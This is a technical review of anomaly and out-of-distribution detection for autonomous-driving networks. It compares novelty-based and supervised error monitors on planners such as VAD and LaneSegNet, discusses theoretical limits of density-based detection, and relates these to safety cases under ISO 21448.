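In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) tested how well a perfect novelty detector would catch the errors of image classifiers. They used the true labels to simulate a detector that rejects every unfamiliar picture and accepts every familiar one. When the unfamiliar pictures showed new kinds of object, this detector typically still missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors, because the classifier also misread some familiar pictures. When the unfamiliar pictures were altered pictures of familiar objects, the detector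 also rejected many that the classifier had identified correctly. One classifier, for example, still identified more than 80% of moderately brightened pictures. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which deals with aircraft landing, cites this work and describes novelty detection as at best a rough proxy for model errors.

Guérin and colleagues also suggest excluding cases the model gets wrong from the normal data. With a simple detector, this raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, while precision stayed at about 68%.

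### Three questions about a monitor

Advani and colleagues built monitors for two trained networks, VAD and LaneSegNet, and left the networks unchanged. VAD uses camera images to plan a car's path for the next three seconds. LaneSegNet uses images from seven cameras to map the lanes around the car. They asked three questions about each network.

1. Does the network make more errors when its embeddings are unusual? To find out, the team compressed the embeddings, fitted a Gaussian mixture on training data and used −log p(z) as the novelty score.
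2. Can a small network predict errors from the embeddings after training on labelled errors? Such a network is called a supervised probe.
3. Do the embeddings improve a monitor that already has the information available outside the network, such as the car's speed and the network's own output?

Only the Gaussian mixture is fitted on normal data alone. The third question matters because a probe can succeed by using information that is easy to get elsewhere. For example, if an embedding encodes the car's speed and fast driving leads to more errors, the probe will predict errors well, but so would a monitor that reads the speedometer.

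### Planning failures

The tests of VAD use nuScenes. A frame counts as a failure if VAD's planned path is on average more than 2 metres from the human driver's path, measured at six points over three seconds, or if the planned path would hit another road user and the driver's path would not. VAD failed in 1,606 of 5,119 frames, or 31%.

| Input to the monitor | Method | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Front-camera embedding | Gaussian mixture | 0.500 |
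| Bird's-eye-view embedding | Gaussian mixture | 0.526 |
| Car's motion and driving command | Supervised | 0.753 |
| Planned path and driving command | Supervised | 0.815 |
| Planning embedding | Supervised | 0.844 |
| Car's motion, command and planned path | Supervised | 0.900 |
| The same plus the planning embedding | Supervised | 0.890 |

The bird's-eye-view embedding is VAD's internal top-down representation of the surroundings. The driving command tells the planner whether to turn or go straight. Novelty in the camera embedding predicts driving failures no better than guessing, and novelty in the bird's-eye-view embedding is barely better. The supervised probe does much better, but a monitor that uses no embeddings does better still, and adding the embedding to that monitor does not improve it. If Advani and colleagues had compared the probe only with the car's motion or only with the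 planned path, the embedding would have looked the most informative.

VAD's failure rate falls from 31.4% to 20.0% if the probe removes the fifth of frames it rates riskiest. It falls to 17.1% with the monitor that uses no embeddings and to 17.6% with the combined monitor.

The gap between the mixtures and the supervised probe, 0.526 versus 0.844, is harder to interpret. The mixtures used the camera and bird's-eye-view embeddings, while the probe used the planning embedding, which VAD computes later. Advani and colleagues report no mixture fitted on the planning embedding, so some of the gap may come from the choice of embedding rather than the labels.

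The definition of failure probably explains some of the success of the car's motion as a predictor. If the planned speed is wrong by a constant Δv, the six points are off by Δv times 0.5, 1.0, 1.5, 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0 seconds, so the average distance is

1.75 s × Δv.

A plan counts as a failure when its position error exceeds 2 metres, which happens once the speed error passes 1.14 m/s. That is 38% of the speed of a car travelling at 3 m/s, but only 8% at 15 m/s. Many such failures may also be harmless, for example if the planner brakes slightly later than the driver did. Errors along the direction of travel are more common than sideways ones. Three seconds ahead, the planned position was more than 1 metre off along the path in 79% of the frames that Advani and colleagues could assess, and more than 1 metre off to the side in 31.5%.

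### Other definitions of failure

The result could depend on this one definition, so the team tried several others. The table shows AUROCs for supervised monitors.

| Failure | Planning embedding | Motion, command and path | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance above 2 m | 0.868 | 0.924 | 0.917 |
| Sideways error above 1 m | 0.875 | 0.909 | 0.903 |
| Final heading off by more than 10° | 0.910 | 0.922 | 0.925 |
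| Less than 1 m from another road user | 0.705 | 0.703 | – |
| Contact with the road boundary | 0.780 | 0.818 | 0.802 |

The monitors' high AUROCs for heading errors are misleading because the monitors mostly detect that the car is turning. Heading errors are rare when the car drives straight and common when it turns, so the driving command alone predicts them with an AUROC of 0.795. On strongly curved paths, where most heading errors occur, all the monitors perform close to chance.

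A monitor can have a high AUROC just by separating turns from straight driving. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 frames show straight driving, with 16 failures, and 200 show turns, with 80 failures. A monitor that scores every turn 1 and everything else 0 has an AUROC of 0.85. Within turns its AUROC is 0.5, so it cannot help a planner decide which turns to reconsider. The problem is milder for sideways errors, which occur in 24.7% of frames on nearly straight paths and 52.5% on strongly curved ones, where the best AUROC drops to about 0.70.

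The first three definitions also favour a monitor that receives the planned path, because they measure how far that path departs from the driver's. The last two depend on the positions of other road users and the road boundary, which the monitor without embeddings does not receive. The planning embedding should have an advantage here, since VAD computes it from information about other road users and the map, but it only matches the other monitor on clearance and does worse on boundary contact. Advani and colleagues give no AUROC for the two combined on clearance, so their results do not show whether the two complement each other there.

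### Errors in lane maps

For LaneSegNet, a frame counts as a failure if the predicted lanes are on average more than 0.5 metres from the real ones. To measure this, the team matched each predicted lane within 25 metres of the car to a real lane and rejected pairs that were too far apart. For each remaining pair, it took points along both lanes and averaged the distance from each point to the nearest point on the other lane. It then averaged the results over all matched lanes in the frame.

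| Input to the monitor | Method | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Camera embeddings, lower half of each image | Gaussian mixture | 0.679 |
| Bird's-eye-view embedding | Gaussian mixture | 0.729 |
| Bird's-eye-view embedding | Supervised | 0.773 |
| Camera and bird's-eye-view embeddings | Supervised | 0.780 |
| Predicted lanes | Supervised | 0.825 |
| Predicted lanes plus both embeddings | Supervised | 0.811 |

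Unusual embeddings help predict driving failures here. At the chosen threshold, the mixture on the bird's-eye-view embedding flags 16% of frames. The average lane error is 0.66 metres in those frames and 0.47 metres in the rest. The association holds for failure thresholds from 0.3 to 0.75 metres, with AUROCs from 0.653 to 0.737. The probe, which uses labels, has an AUROC only 0.044 higher than the mixture on the same embedding.

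The predicted lanes are again the best source of information. The monitor receives 167 numbers describing them, including measures of the network's confidence, the smoothness of each lane and the consistency of its width. A predicted lane that wobbles or changes width is suspicious in itself, as is an impossible acceleration in a recorded track.

The test leaves out some of the worst errors. Advani and colleagues excluded frames in which no predicted lane matched a real one, because no average distance could be calculated for them. The test also does not count missed lanes or predicted lanes that do not exist.

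### Why the two models might differ

One possible reason is that VAD depends less on its images than LaneSegNet does. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023) found that the car's own speed, acceleration and turning largely determine the paths that planners predict on nuScenes, at the expense of sensor information. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (Tang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) attributes this partly to the amount of straight driving in the dataset, but mainly to network designs that mix the car's motion into the image features early, which lets the planner drive "by inertia". If VAD mostly continues the car's current motion, an unusual image will change its planned path little, and image novelty will be a poor predictor of its errors. LaneSegNet cannot rely on the car's motion in this way, because speed does not determine where the lanes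 are.

How the team summarised the embeddings may also matter. For VAD, they averaged the bird's-eye-view embedding over the whole area around the car and used only the front camera. For LaneSegNet, they kept separate values for four parts of the area and used all seven cameras. A car cutting in from the left changes an average over the whole scene much less than an average over one quarter of it. VAD's 0.526 might improve with a finer summary, but the experiment doesn't separate this explanation from the first.

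### What the embeddings add

In both models, adding embeddings to the best other monitor slightly lowered AUROC or left it almost unchanged. For LaneSegNet, the change was −0.014 (95% confidence interval −0.035 to 0.008). Repeating the training with five random seeds gave an average change of +0.006, again with an interval that includes zero.

The embeddings may still contain further information. VAD computes its candidate paths from the planning embedding, and the driving command selects one of them, so a perfect probe given both could recover the planned path. An ideal monitor could also ignore any input that did not help, so the drop from 0.900 to 0.890 must come from the difficulty of training a small network on 536 inputs instead of 24. Advani and colleagues also trained a second network to correct the first monitor's errors, with no clear improvement. They acknowledge that more capable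 monitors might find something their simple ones missed.

In *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a monitor on the embeddings of four planners to predict whether the planned path would come within 1 metre of another road user. Adding each planner's own forecasts of where those road users would go significantly improved the monitor's predictions for all four planners. For VAD, one of the four, AUROC rose from 0.85 to 0.91.

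Xiong and colleagues also tested a plain rule that checks whether the planned path overlaps with the forecasts. The rule's average precision was about the same as that of the monitor that used only embeddings. Their ablation keeps the embeddings in every version, so it does not show how well a trained monitor would do with the forecasts alone.

The monitors could also brake the car in a simulator built from real recordings. Without a monitor, the planner UniAD collided in 63.9% of dangerous scenarios. Braking reduced this to 33.3% with the rule, 26.5% with embeddings alone and 23.7% with embeddings and forecasts. On ordinary nuScenes driving, though, the best monitor detected only 34% to 54% of the predicted collision episodes, depending on the planner, at one false alarm every two minutes.

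Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence in favour of embeddings in *SRP*. They ran three planners in CARLA and trained a probe on each planner's embeddings to predict collisions, traffic violations and wrong turns within the next two seconds. For the planner VAD, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.853, compared with 0.810 for a score based on how much recent plans and controls had changed. For DriveTransformer, the probe reached 0.833 and the score 0.715, but training the score on labelled failures raised its AUROC to 0.791.

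With thresholds fixed in advance, the simpler score gave a warning before 60% of DriveTransformer's failures and the probe before 44%, at similar false-alarm rates. Liang and colleagues did not add the embeddings to their baselines, and they state that their results do not isolate the value of the information in the embeddings. The probes also learned from labelled failures, so their success is not evidence that a detector fitted only on normal data would work.

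### Density and supervision in path prediction

In *Joint Out-of-Distribution Detection and Uncertainty Estimation for Trajectory Prediction* (2023), Wiederer, Schmidt and colleagues, the team behind the R-U-MAAD benchmark, had already compared novelty with supervised error prediction on a task without images. They trained a network to forecast road users' paths from their past movements and a detailed map. They fitted a six-component Gaussian mixture to its embeddings and, separately, trained a small network on the same embeddings to estimate the forecasting error.

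The data comes from *Shifts* (2021), a collection recorded by Yandex's self-driving fleet. The training sequences show Moscow in dry weather. About 27% of the 36,804 test sequences count as new because they were recorded in other cities, such as Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor, or in rain or snow.

The team used AUROC to measure how well the anomaly score separated new conditions from familiar ones. They also removed the sequences with the highest scores step by step and plotted the average forecasting error of the rest. The area under that curve is smaller when the score identifies the worst forecasts.

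| Score | AUROC for new conditions | Area under the error curve |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixture | 0.568 | 0.440 |
| Supervised error estimate | 0.523 | 0.232 |
| Random order | 0.5 | 0.536 |
| Perfect order of errors | – | 0.190 |

Wiederer and colleagues conclude that density estimation is better for finding new scenarios and supervision is better for predicting errors. The second claim is well supported, since the supervised estimate closes 88% of the gap between a random and a perfect ranking, while the mixture model closes 28%. Novelty is therefore weakly related to error here.

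The evidence for the first half is an AUROC of only 0.568. The team also used labelled examples of new conditions to choose the number of components, so the result does not come from normal data alone. The task may be too hard with these inputs. The network receives no images, so it can detect snow only through its effect on how people move, and many drives in a new city resemble drives in Moscow. The average forecasting error was about 20% higher in the new conditions, which suggests that they were somewhat harder but not radically different.

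### Rare events and the case for novelty detection

One defence of novelty detection is that it was never meant to predict everyday errors. Advani and colleagues tested on ordinary validation data from the same collection as the training data, so few scenes differed much from those in training. A planner that fails in 31% of frames must therefore be failing mostly in familiar situations.

A simple calculation supports this objection, showing that a detector could be very good at catching rare dangers and still look useless in this test. Suppose that five of the 5,119 frames showed something the planner had never encountered, that the planner failed in all five, and that the novelty detector gave them the five highest scores. If the detector scored the other frames at random, its AUROC would be about 0.502, compared with 0.500 for a fully random detector.

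Another argument for novelty detection does not depend on its accuracy in everyday driving. A supervised probe learns from past failures, so its estimate may be wrong in a situation unlike any in its training data. Wiederer and colleagues therefore recommend caution when the estimated error is low but novelty is high. Stocco, Weiss and colleagues (2019) similarly argue in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* that developers do not know the unexpected conditions in advance, or they would have used them to train a better driving network.

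In a simulation experiment by Stocco and colleagues, unusual camera images predicted many driving failures. The researchers trained networks to reconstruct images from normal driving, then added night, rain and snow, which the driving networks had not been trained on. High reconstruction error preceded 77% of crashes and departures from the road, by up to six seconds, with a false-alarm rate of 1% in normal conditions. However, the researchers deliberately chose large changes in conditions, and they measured novelty from reconstructed images rather than embeddings.

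On the new conditions in the Shifts data, the supervised estimate still predicted errors far better than the mixture did, with an area of 0.272 against 0.462 (lower is better). This is evidence against the defence, because the benefit of supervision carried over to rain, snow and unfamiliar cities. However, these changes are milder than the ones a defender has in mind.

None of these experiments tested the defender's claim directly by recording a planner's errors in rare, naturally occurring events and then adding a novelty score to a good monitor of its motion and outputs. Advani and colleagues could not do so with their data, and they also note that they used only two models, simple probes and open-loop tests, in which a human drives and the planner's path is never carried out. An open-loop planner cannot recover from a small mistake or let it grow into a large one, so the frames counted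 as failures are only a proxy for what would have happened on the road.

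## What each experiment counts as an anomaly, and why a choice is unavoidable

The seven tests follow much the same protocol, but each uses its own definition of an anomaly. In the table, "labels" include any information about which cases were anomalies, even if it came from a rule.

| Test | Normal data | Anomalies | Unit scored | Share of anomalies | Where labels entered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
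| Fertig and colleagues | nuScenes tracks | Copies with one false speed | Track | 50% | Evaluation |
| Wiederer and colleagues | Argoverse tracks | Staged bad driving | Time step | About 20% | SVM settings, evaluation |
| Lyu and colleagues | Unchecked freeway recordings | Scenes with a short time to collision | Five-second scene | At least 12% | Choice of scene score, evaluation |
| Ji and colleagues | Dashcam frames before accidents | Accident frames | Video frame | An accident in every video | Selection of normal frames, evaluation |
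| Keser and colleagues | Mainly Cityscapes images | Images from other datasets, altered images | Image | About 50% in one test | Threshold, evaluation |
| Sinha and colleagues | Simulated drives | Recreated incidents | Scene | No effect on balanced accuracy | Corrected scene descriptions, evaluation |
| Advani and colleagues | nuScenes training frames | Planning errors | Frame | 31% | Supervised probes, evaluation |

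The 50% share of anomalies in the camera images is inferred from the lens-flare test, where one weak encoder had an AUROC of 0.54 and an AUPR of 0.53. When a detector barely beats guessing, its AUPR is close to the share of anomalies.

Only Fertig and colleagues report no use of labels before the evaluation. They do not explain why they chose 15 neighbours for LOF or five components for the Gaussian mixture, so it is unclear whether test results influenced those settings. For the accident videos, labels even determined which frames the detector was trained on as normal, because those frames were selected using the annotators' start times.

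### Why the scores cannot be ranked

An AUROC of 0.99 on painted-in objects does not make an image monitor better than an accident detector with 0.744. AUROC measures how well a score separates one set of anomalies from one set of normal cases, and changing either set changes the result. If a share w of the anomalies belongs to type 1 and the rest to type 2, then for the same detector and normal cases

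AUROC = w × (AUROC for type 1) + (1 − w) × (AUROC for type 2).

On MAAD, the constant-velocity model has an AUROC of 0.969 for skidding and 0.632 for wrong-way driving. Its AUROC would be about 0.90 on a test with four skids for every wrong-way drive, and about 0.70 on a test with four wrong-way drives for every skid.

The false-alarm rate also depends on whether an experiment counts frames or scenes. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags 1% of normal frames, and an operator reviews every 20-frame scene that contains a flag. If the errors were independent, the operator would review 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, of normal scenes. Neighbouring frames look alike, so the real figure would be lower, but it could still be well above 1%.

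The detectors can be ranked fairly only if they score the same cases. This is difficult when one takes object lists and another takes camera images, although nuScenes could supply both.

### Four meanings of "anomaly"

An anomaly can be something rare in traffic, something absent from the normal data, something that breaks a traffic rule, or something dangerous. These meanings overlap, but for any two of them, an event can fit either one without fitting the other.

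| Pair | First without the second | Second without the first |
|---|---|---|
| Rare / absent from the data | An ambulance in nuScenes, whose developers looked for rare objects | Driving on the left in Singapore, for a detector fitted on tracks from Miami and Pittsburgh |
| Rare / rule-breaking | A horse-drawn carriage keeping to its lane | Driving slightly above the speed limit |
| Rare / dangerous | A trailer carrying a well-secured tree | Tailgating |
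| Absent / rule-breaking | A new model of delivery van with an odd shape | Rolling through a stop sign, if many recorded drivers did so |
| Absent / dangerous | A parked car with an unfamiliar paint job | A left turn across oncoming traffic |
| Rule-breaking / dangerous | Crossing a solid line on an empty road | A deer jumping onto the road |

A detector fitted on unlabelled driving data can directly detect only behaviour that is rare in that data or absent from it. An object list does not include the speed limit or the injuries that followed a manoeuvre. The detector can therefore find rule-breaking or danger only when they are linked to unfamiliar behaviour, and how strongly they are linked varies from case to case.

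The staged tests come closest to defining an anomaly as rule-breaking. *Anomaly Detection in Multi-Agent Trajectories for Automated Driving* (2021), which introduced MAAD, defined its 11 types of anomaly by broken driving rules or careless behaviour. The accident videos and the time-to-collision rule define anomalies by danger, and the image tests define them by absence from the training set.

Fertig and colleagues also define anomalies as data that is absent from the dataset or under-represented in it. They base this on the SOTIF standard, ISO 21448, which sorts driving scenarios into four areas by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. They count both known areas as normal because they assume the vehicle can handle anything in its development and test data. The planner VAD often fails on ordinary validation data, which contradicts that assumption.

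### Taxonomies of corner cases

Researchers often call unusual or difficult driving situations "corner cases", and several have tried to classify them. *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (2021) sorts them into five levels, ordered by how hard they are to detect: pixel, domain, object, scene and scenario. A scenario-level case is visible only over a sequence of images.

*One Ontology to Rule Them All* (2022) presents an extended version by Heidecker and colleagues, which has separate levels for hardware faults and physical effects on the sensor. Most levels in this version correspond to tests described above.

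| Level | Examples from the taxonomy | Closest test |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Dead pixel, broken lens | None |
| Physical | Dirt on the lens, overexposure | Artificial raindrops and lens flare |
| Domain | Moving from Europe to the United States | Indian street scenes |
| Object | An animal | Cargo on the road |
| Scene | People on a billboard | Stop sign on a billboard |
| Scenario | A person breaking a traffic rule, a car accident | Staged driving, accident videos |

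Falsified speeds do not clearly fit these levels, which describe camera or lidar data, because the false reading is in the object list. Planning errors do not fit either, since they depend on what the planner does with a scene. An engineer cannot determine from a classification of inputs alone which ones a particular vehicle will handle badly.

*A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) criticises earlier frameworks for leaving out the perception model's training data. Its table of corner cases separates three kinds of scenario:

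- An anomalous scenario did not occur in training and has a high potential for collision.
- A novel scenario did not occur in training but has no increased potential for collision.
- A risky scenario did occur in training and can still lead to a collision.

In these terms, a perfect novelty detector would flag anomalous and novel scenarios alike and accept every risky one.

### Anomalies that a detector always accepts

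However good the detector is, some anomalies will always escape it. Let s(x) be the anomaly score of an input x, including the encoder's work, and let τ be the threshold. The detector accepts every input in the region

A = {x : s(x) ≤ τ}.

Let P be the distribution of normal data, and suppose that the detector accepts some of it, so P(A) > 0. Pick a part B of A that contains some of the normal data but not all of it. This is possible unless all normal cases are identical. Now define a new distribution Q by drawing normal cases and keeping only those in B:

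Q(C) = P(C ∩ B) / P(B) for any set of inputs C.

Q differs from P, because Q(B) = 1 while P(B) < 1. Cases from Q are therefore out-of-distribution in the formal sense. But they all lie in B, which is inside A, so the detector never flags them.

The accepted region usually includes abnormal driving as well as normal driving. With the constant-velocity model, for example, any threshold that accepts a car driving steadily on the correct side of the road also accepts a ghost driver moving just as steadily on the wrong side. For some choices of B, every case drawn from Q does look like normal driving. If B contains only stationary cars, Q describes traffic in which nobody moves, which is strange as a whole even though each track is ordinary.

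Lowering the threshold shrinks A but causes more false alarms, and A becomes empty only when the detector flags everything. The proof does not show that the missed anomalies occur on real roads, or that they would matter there. An engineer has to argue both points from knowledge of traffic.

### A failure at every threshold

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, prove a stronger result. For any score, some anomaly distributions make the detection rate equal the false-alarm rate at every threshold, which means an AUROC of 0.5. This is true even if the detector knows the normal distribution perfectly.

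The theorem assumes that different inputs can share the same score for more than a negligible portion of the normal data. This assumption is very mild, because a score is a single number and an embedding may have 32 or more dimensions. The proof moves probability between inputs that share a score, which leaves the distribution of scores unchanged.

Their example uses two independent quantities, each following a standard bell curve, and takes the log-density as the score. The log-density depends only on the distance from the origin. To make an anomaly, they move each normal point (x₁, x₂) to (z, z), where

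z² = (x₁² + x₂²)/2.

The point (3, 4) moves to about (3.54, 3.54), which is also 5 units from the origin and has the same density. All the anomalies now lie on a diagonal line, but their scores have exactly the same distribution as normal scores. Suppose the two numbers were a car's deviations from its usual speed and lane position. A detector that checked whether they were equal would find every anomaly, but an engineer would have to know to make that check. The check would raise no false alarms, because two independent continuous quantities practically never match.

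The result applies to detectors that judge one case at a time. An analyst who plotted a thousand cases together would notice the line immediately.

### When learning from normal data can succeed

Zhang and colleagues give the detector the true distribution of normal data. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) studies the more realistic problem of learning from samples. It calls detection learnable if some algorithm, given enough normal samples, gets close to the lowest error its family of classifiers allows. The same algorithm must do this for every pair of normal and anomaly distributions under consideration.

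The extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), shows that out-of-distribution detection cannot be learned if every pair of normal and anomalous distributions is allowed and the family of detectors offers any choice about what to flag. The basic obstacle is that the two distributions can overlap, and an input that both can produce has no single correct label.

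Ruling out overlap is not enough. Detection remains unlearnable under these conditions:

- For every input, the family contains a classifier that flags it.
- The family has a finite VC dimension, meaning that there is a limit to how many points it can divide in every possible way. Ordinary neural networks of a fixed size usually satisfy this.
- There is no upper limit on how many different inputs a classifier in the family can accept.

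Positive results require stronger assumptions. If the inputs are bounded and the normal data can come from only finitely many distributions, detection is learnable exactly when a "compatibility" condition holds. This condition requires that, for each normal distribution, a single classifier be nearly as good as possible both at accepting normal cases and at rejecting cases from every anomaly distribution that might accompany it. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect a universal detection algorithm.

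Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) give more usable conditions in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. They confirm that a lack of overlap between normal cases and anomalies does not guarantee that detection is learnable, even if the number of samples needed is allowed to vary from one distribution to another. Detection does become learnable if every possible anomaly is more than a known distance τ from every possible normal case.

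The method accepts an input only if the samples and the assumption together rule out its being an anomaly. When the gap τ is known, this is the nearest-neighbour detector with straight-line distance, which accepts an input x if it lies within τ of a stored normal case and flags it otherwise. If the assumption holds, the detector never misses an anomaly, and its false-alarm rate falls towards zero as the amount of normal data grows.

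If the normal region also has a known maximum diameter, engineers can calculate in advance how many samples will be enough, but the number may be impractically large. Suppose the normal cases filled a ball of radius 5τ in 32 dimensions, the size of the embeddings that Fertig and colleagues used. If each stored case covers a ball of radius τ, covering the whole region would take at least 5³², or about 2 × 10²², stored cases. Real driving probably occupies a much smaller part of the embedding space, so it should need far fewer cases, but I can't say how many.

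### Low density depends on the representation

As with the raw tracks, which cases have a low density depends on how the data is represented. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, raise this as a general objection to using low density to identify anomalies. They argue that, with unlimited data, a reversible change of representation should not change which cases count as anomalies, because it loses no information, but it can change which cases have a low density.

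Here is an example. Let x be a car's speed as a fraction of the highest possible speed, and suppose that its density is p(x) = 2x between 0 and 1, so fast cars are more common than slow ones. An engineer now records u = x⁴ instead. The density of u is

q(u) = p(x) / (du/dx) = 2x / (4x³) = 1/(2x²).

| Recorded quantity | Density for the car with x = 0.2 | Density for the car with x = 0.8 | Less likely car |
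|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.4 | 1.6 | The slow one |
| x² | 1 | 1 | Neither |
| x⁴ | 12.5 | 0.78 | The fast one |

A detector that flags the 10% of traffic with the lowest density will flag speeds below 32% of the maximum if its input is the speed x, but speeds above 95% of the maximum if its input is x⁴. The results differ even though the traffic is the same, both density models are perfect, and x and x⁴ can be calculated from each other.

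Le Lan and Dinh prove that an engineer can produce any ranking this way. In one dimension, recording

f(x) = ∫₀ˣ p(t)/s(t) dt

gives the case x the density s(x), for any continuous function s that stays above some positive number. The proof assumes continuous data with a positive density throughout a convex region. In two or more dimensions, a reversible change can also swap the densities of a normal case and an anomaly while leaving the overall distribution exactly as it was. Some encoders push their embeddings towards a bell curve, and this result means that doing so does not determine which cases end up in its tails.

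Another of their examples shows how rarity and low density can differ. In an image of almost all black pixels, a few white ones stand out. But the white pixels all have nearly the same colour value, while the black ones are spread over many dark shades, so both groups have the same density. The density score instead picks out a dark grey that is hard to see. For the same reason, a density detector could miss a sensor fault that always produces the same wrong value if the fault occurred in the normal data.

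Choosing an encoder therefore means assuming which differences matter. The encoder determines which cases are close together and how much of the embedding space each kind of driving occupies. Most encoders also discard information, so the choice matters more than a reversible change of coordinates would. LOF did far better on Fertig and colleagues' embeddings than on raw tracks, and a different encoder might favour a different kind of error.

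### The hidden guess about anomalies

Comparing two densities removes the dependence on coordinates. If p_out is the density of anomalies, the ratio

p_out(x) / p(x)

stays the same under any reversible change, because both densities change by the same factor. In the speed example, suppose anomalous speeds are spread evenly over x. The ratio is 1/(2x), or 2.5 for the slow car and 0.625 for the fast one. After the change to u = x⁴, it is 31.25/12.5 for the slow car and 0.488/0.781 for the fast one, which gives the same two values.

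The ratio requires a guess about where the anomalies will be, but so does scoring by density alone, which assumes that anomalies are spread evenly over whatever coordinates the detector receives. An even spread over x⁴ would put 59% of anomalies above 80% of the maximum speed and only 0.16% below 20%, a distribution few engineers would choose deliberately.

Zhang and colleagues object that if the density of normal data is exactly zero at a point, it remains zero after any reversible change of coordinates, so anomalies outside the range of normal data would still rank as the least likely. Le Lan and Dinh answer that even slight Gaussian noise makes every input possible in principle, and that deep density models spread some probability over the entire input space.

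Both points are mathematically correct, and the dispute is over which situation is realistic. Zhang and colleagues concede that the absence of overlap is "untestable". The objection offers limited help to an engineer with a finite set of tracks, because someone still has to decide how far the normal range extends from the stored cases. That decision requires a distance measure, and distances also change with the representation.

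### Do these methods answer the wrong question?

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that improving the detectors cannot fix the mismatch. Distance-based methods measure how far an input's features are from those of the training data, and uncertainty-based methods measure how unsure a classifier is about its label. Neither measures whether the input came from a different distribution.

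A clear example is a network trained to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks. Its training didn't require it to tell cats from dogs, so it gives both similar features. A Mahalanobis detector reached an AUROC of only 0.537 when dogs were the anomalies.

To test how much information the features contain, Li and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on the features of both normal images and anomalies, which a real detector could not do. On their hardest comparison, the classifier's AUROC stayed below 0.95 even with the largest DINOv2 encoder. They call the shortfall irreducible, which is too strong, since a non-linear classifier might separate some of the remaining cases. The result is still good evidence that part of the problem lies in the encoder.

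The detectors also left much of the available information unused. Keeping only the feature-space directions that best suited a set of anomalies raised the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC by more than ten percentage points on average. But the best directions for one set made detection worse on others, so an engineer who has only normal data cannot know which directions to keep.

More accurate density models do not solve this problem. Li and colleagues fitted a Gaussian mixture to image features and then deliberately made it less accurate by replacing its covariances, step by step, with the same spherical covariance, and detection improved at every step.

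In a second example, normal data follows a bell curve centred on 0 and anomalies follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A correct model of the normal data gives an AUROC of about 0.86. A model wrongly centred far below 0 gives about 0.92 because it treats higher values as more anomalous, while the correct model also gives high anomaly scores to normal values far below 0, where there are hardly any anomalies. Relying on the wrong model requires knowing that anomalies tend to have higher values. The same kind of knowledge made measures of unusually small gaps useful for predicting crashes.

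The critique applies most directly to classifiers trained with labels. The encoders in the driving tests were mostly trained without labels, or on images and captions, so they are more likely to preserve details that a cat classifier would drop. But the tests with DINOv2 and density models suggest that these encoders have the same problem. Li and colleagues also consider adding a class for "anything else", and cite autonomous driving as a case where this is difficult because the unfamiliar inputs differ each time.

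For mild changes in appearance, they suggest making the model cope with the change instead of flagging it.

### Assumptions that can be stated and tested

The impossibility results rule out a detector for all conceivable anomalies, but no vehicle needs one. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021), which addresses the related problem of making models perform well on new distributions, recommends looking for assumptions that are roughly true in real problems and strong enough to improve results. Garov and Chaudhuri's gap τ is one such assumption for detection. For tracked objects, a more specific one would be that perception errors make a road user's position and speed inconsistent with each other.

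Engineers can check some of these assumptions with known anomalies. To test whether an encoder preserves the relevant information, they can train a small classifier on embeddings of normal cases and one type of anomaly, as Li and colleagues did. If the classifier fails, the information may be missing, and trying different detectors on the same embeddings is unlikely to help much. If the classifier succeeds but the detector fails, the problem is more likely to be the distance measure or density model.

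To test for a gap, an engineer can measure the distance from each known anomaly to its nearest normal neighbour and compare it with the distances between normal cases from separate recordings. If a wrong-way driver lies closer to a stored track than most normal drivers do, the assumption of a gap is false for that encoder and type of anomaly.

The definition of an anomaly needs testing too. Advani and colleagues recommend checking conclusions against several definitions of failure, and the other tests would benefit from the same check. Researchers could test a monitor for wrong-way driving on staged drives, recorded incidents and recordings of legal traffic in unfamiliar cities. If it flagged the legal traffic as often as the wrong-way drivers, its score would mainly measure unfamiliarity.

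These checks are much better at refuting an assumption than at confirming it. A gap between normal traffic and ten known types of anomaly is weak evidence that an eleventh type would also be separated, particularly if the engineer chose the encoder because it worked on the first ten. Setting aside entire types of anomaly until every choice is final would give a fairer estimate, although somebody already knew about those types too.

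## What these tests can contribute to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It consists of claims, evidence, and the reasoning that connects them. For an automated vehicle, the main claim might be that it poses no unreasonable risk on motorways in dry weather. Narrower claims support it, for example, that the perception system detects stopped vehicles in time.

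In a safety case, a claim about an anomaly monitor would be one of the narrower claims. An AUROC alone cannot support it, because an AUROC does not depend on a particular threshold or on how anyone responds to a flag. A more useful claim would be that the monitor flags at least 20% of tracks with a certain fault and at most 1% of normal tracks, and that engineers correct the fault within a month. Tests like those described so far can provide evidence for the two rates, but not for the correction time, which depends on what the manufacturer does with the flags.

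### Known and unknown hazards

ISO 21448, published in 2022, divides driving scenarios into four areas.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: following a car at a safe distance in clear weather | Area 2: low sun that developers know can blind the camera |
| Unknown | Area 4: an odd-looking van that the vehicle would handle well | Area 3: a stop sign on a billboard, before anyone had thought of it |

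Developers reduce area 2 by improving the system or restricting where it may drive. They reduce area 3 by looking for unknown hazards through analysis and tests on varied roads, and each hazard they find moves to area 2. They can never show that area 3 is empty, so they have to argue that the remaining risk meets criteria they set beforehand.

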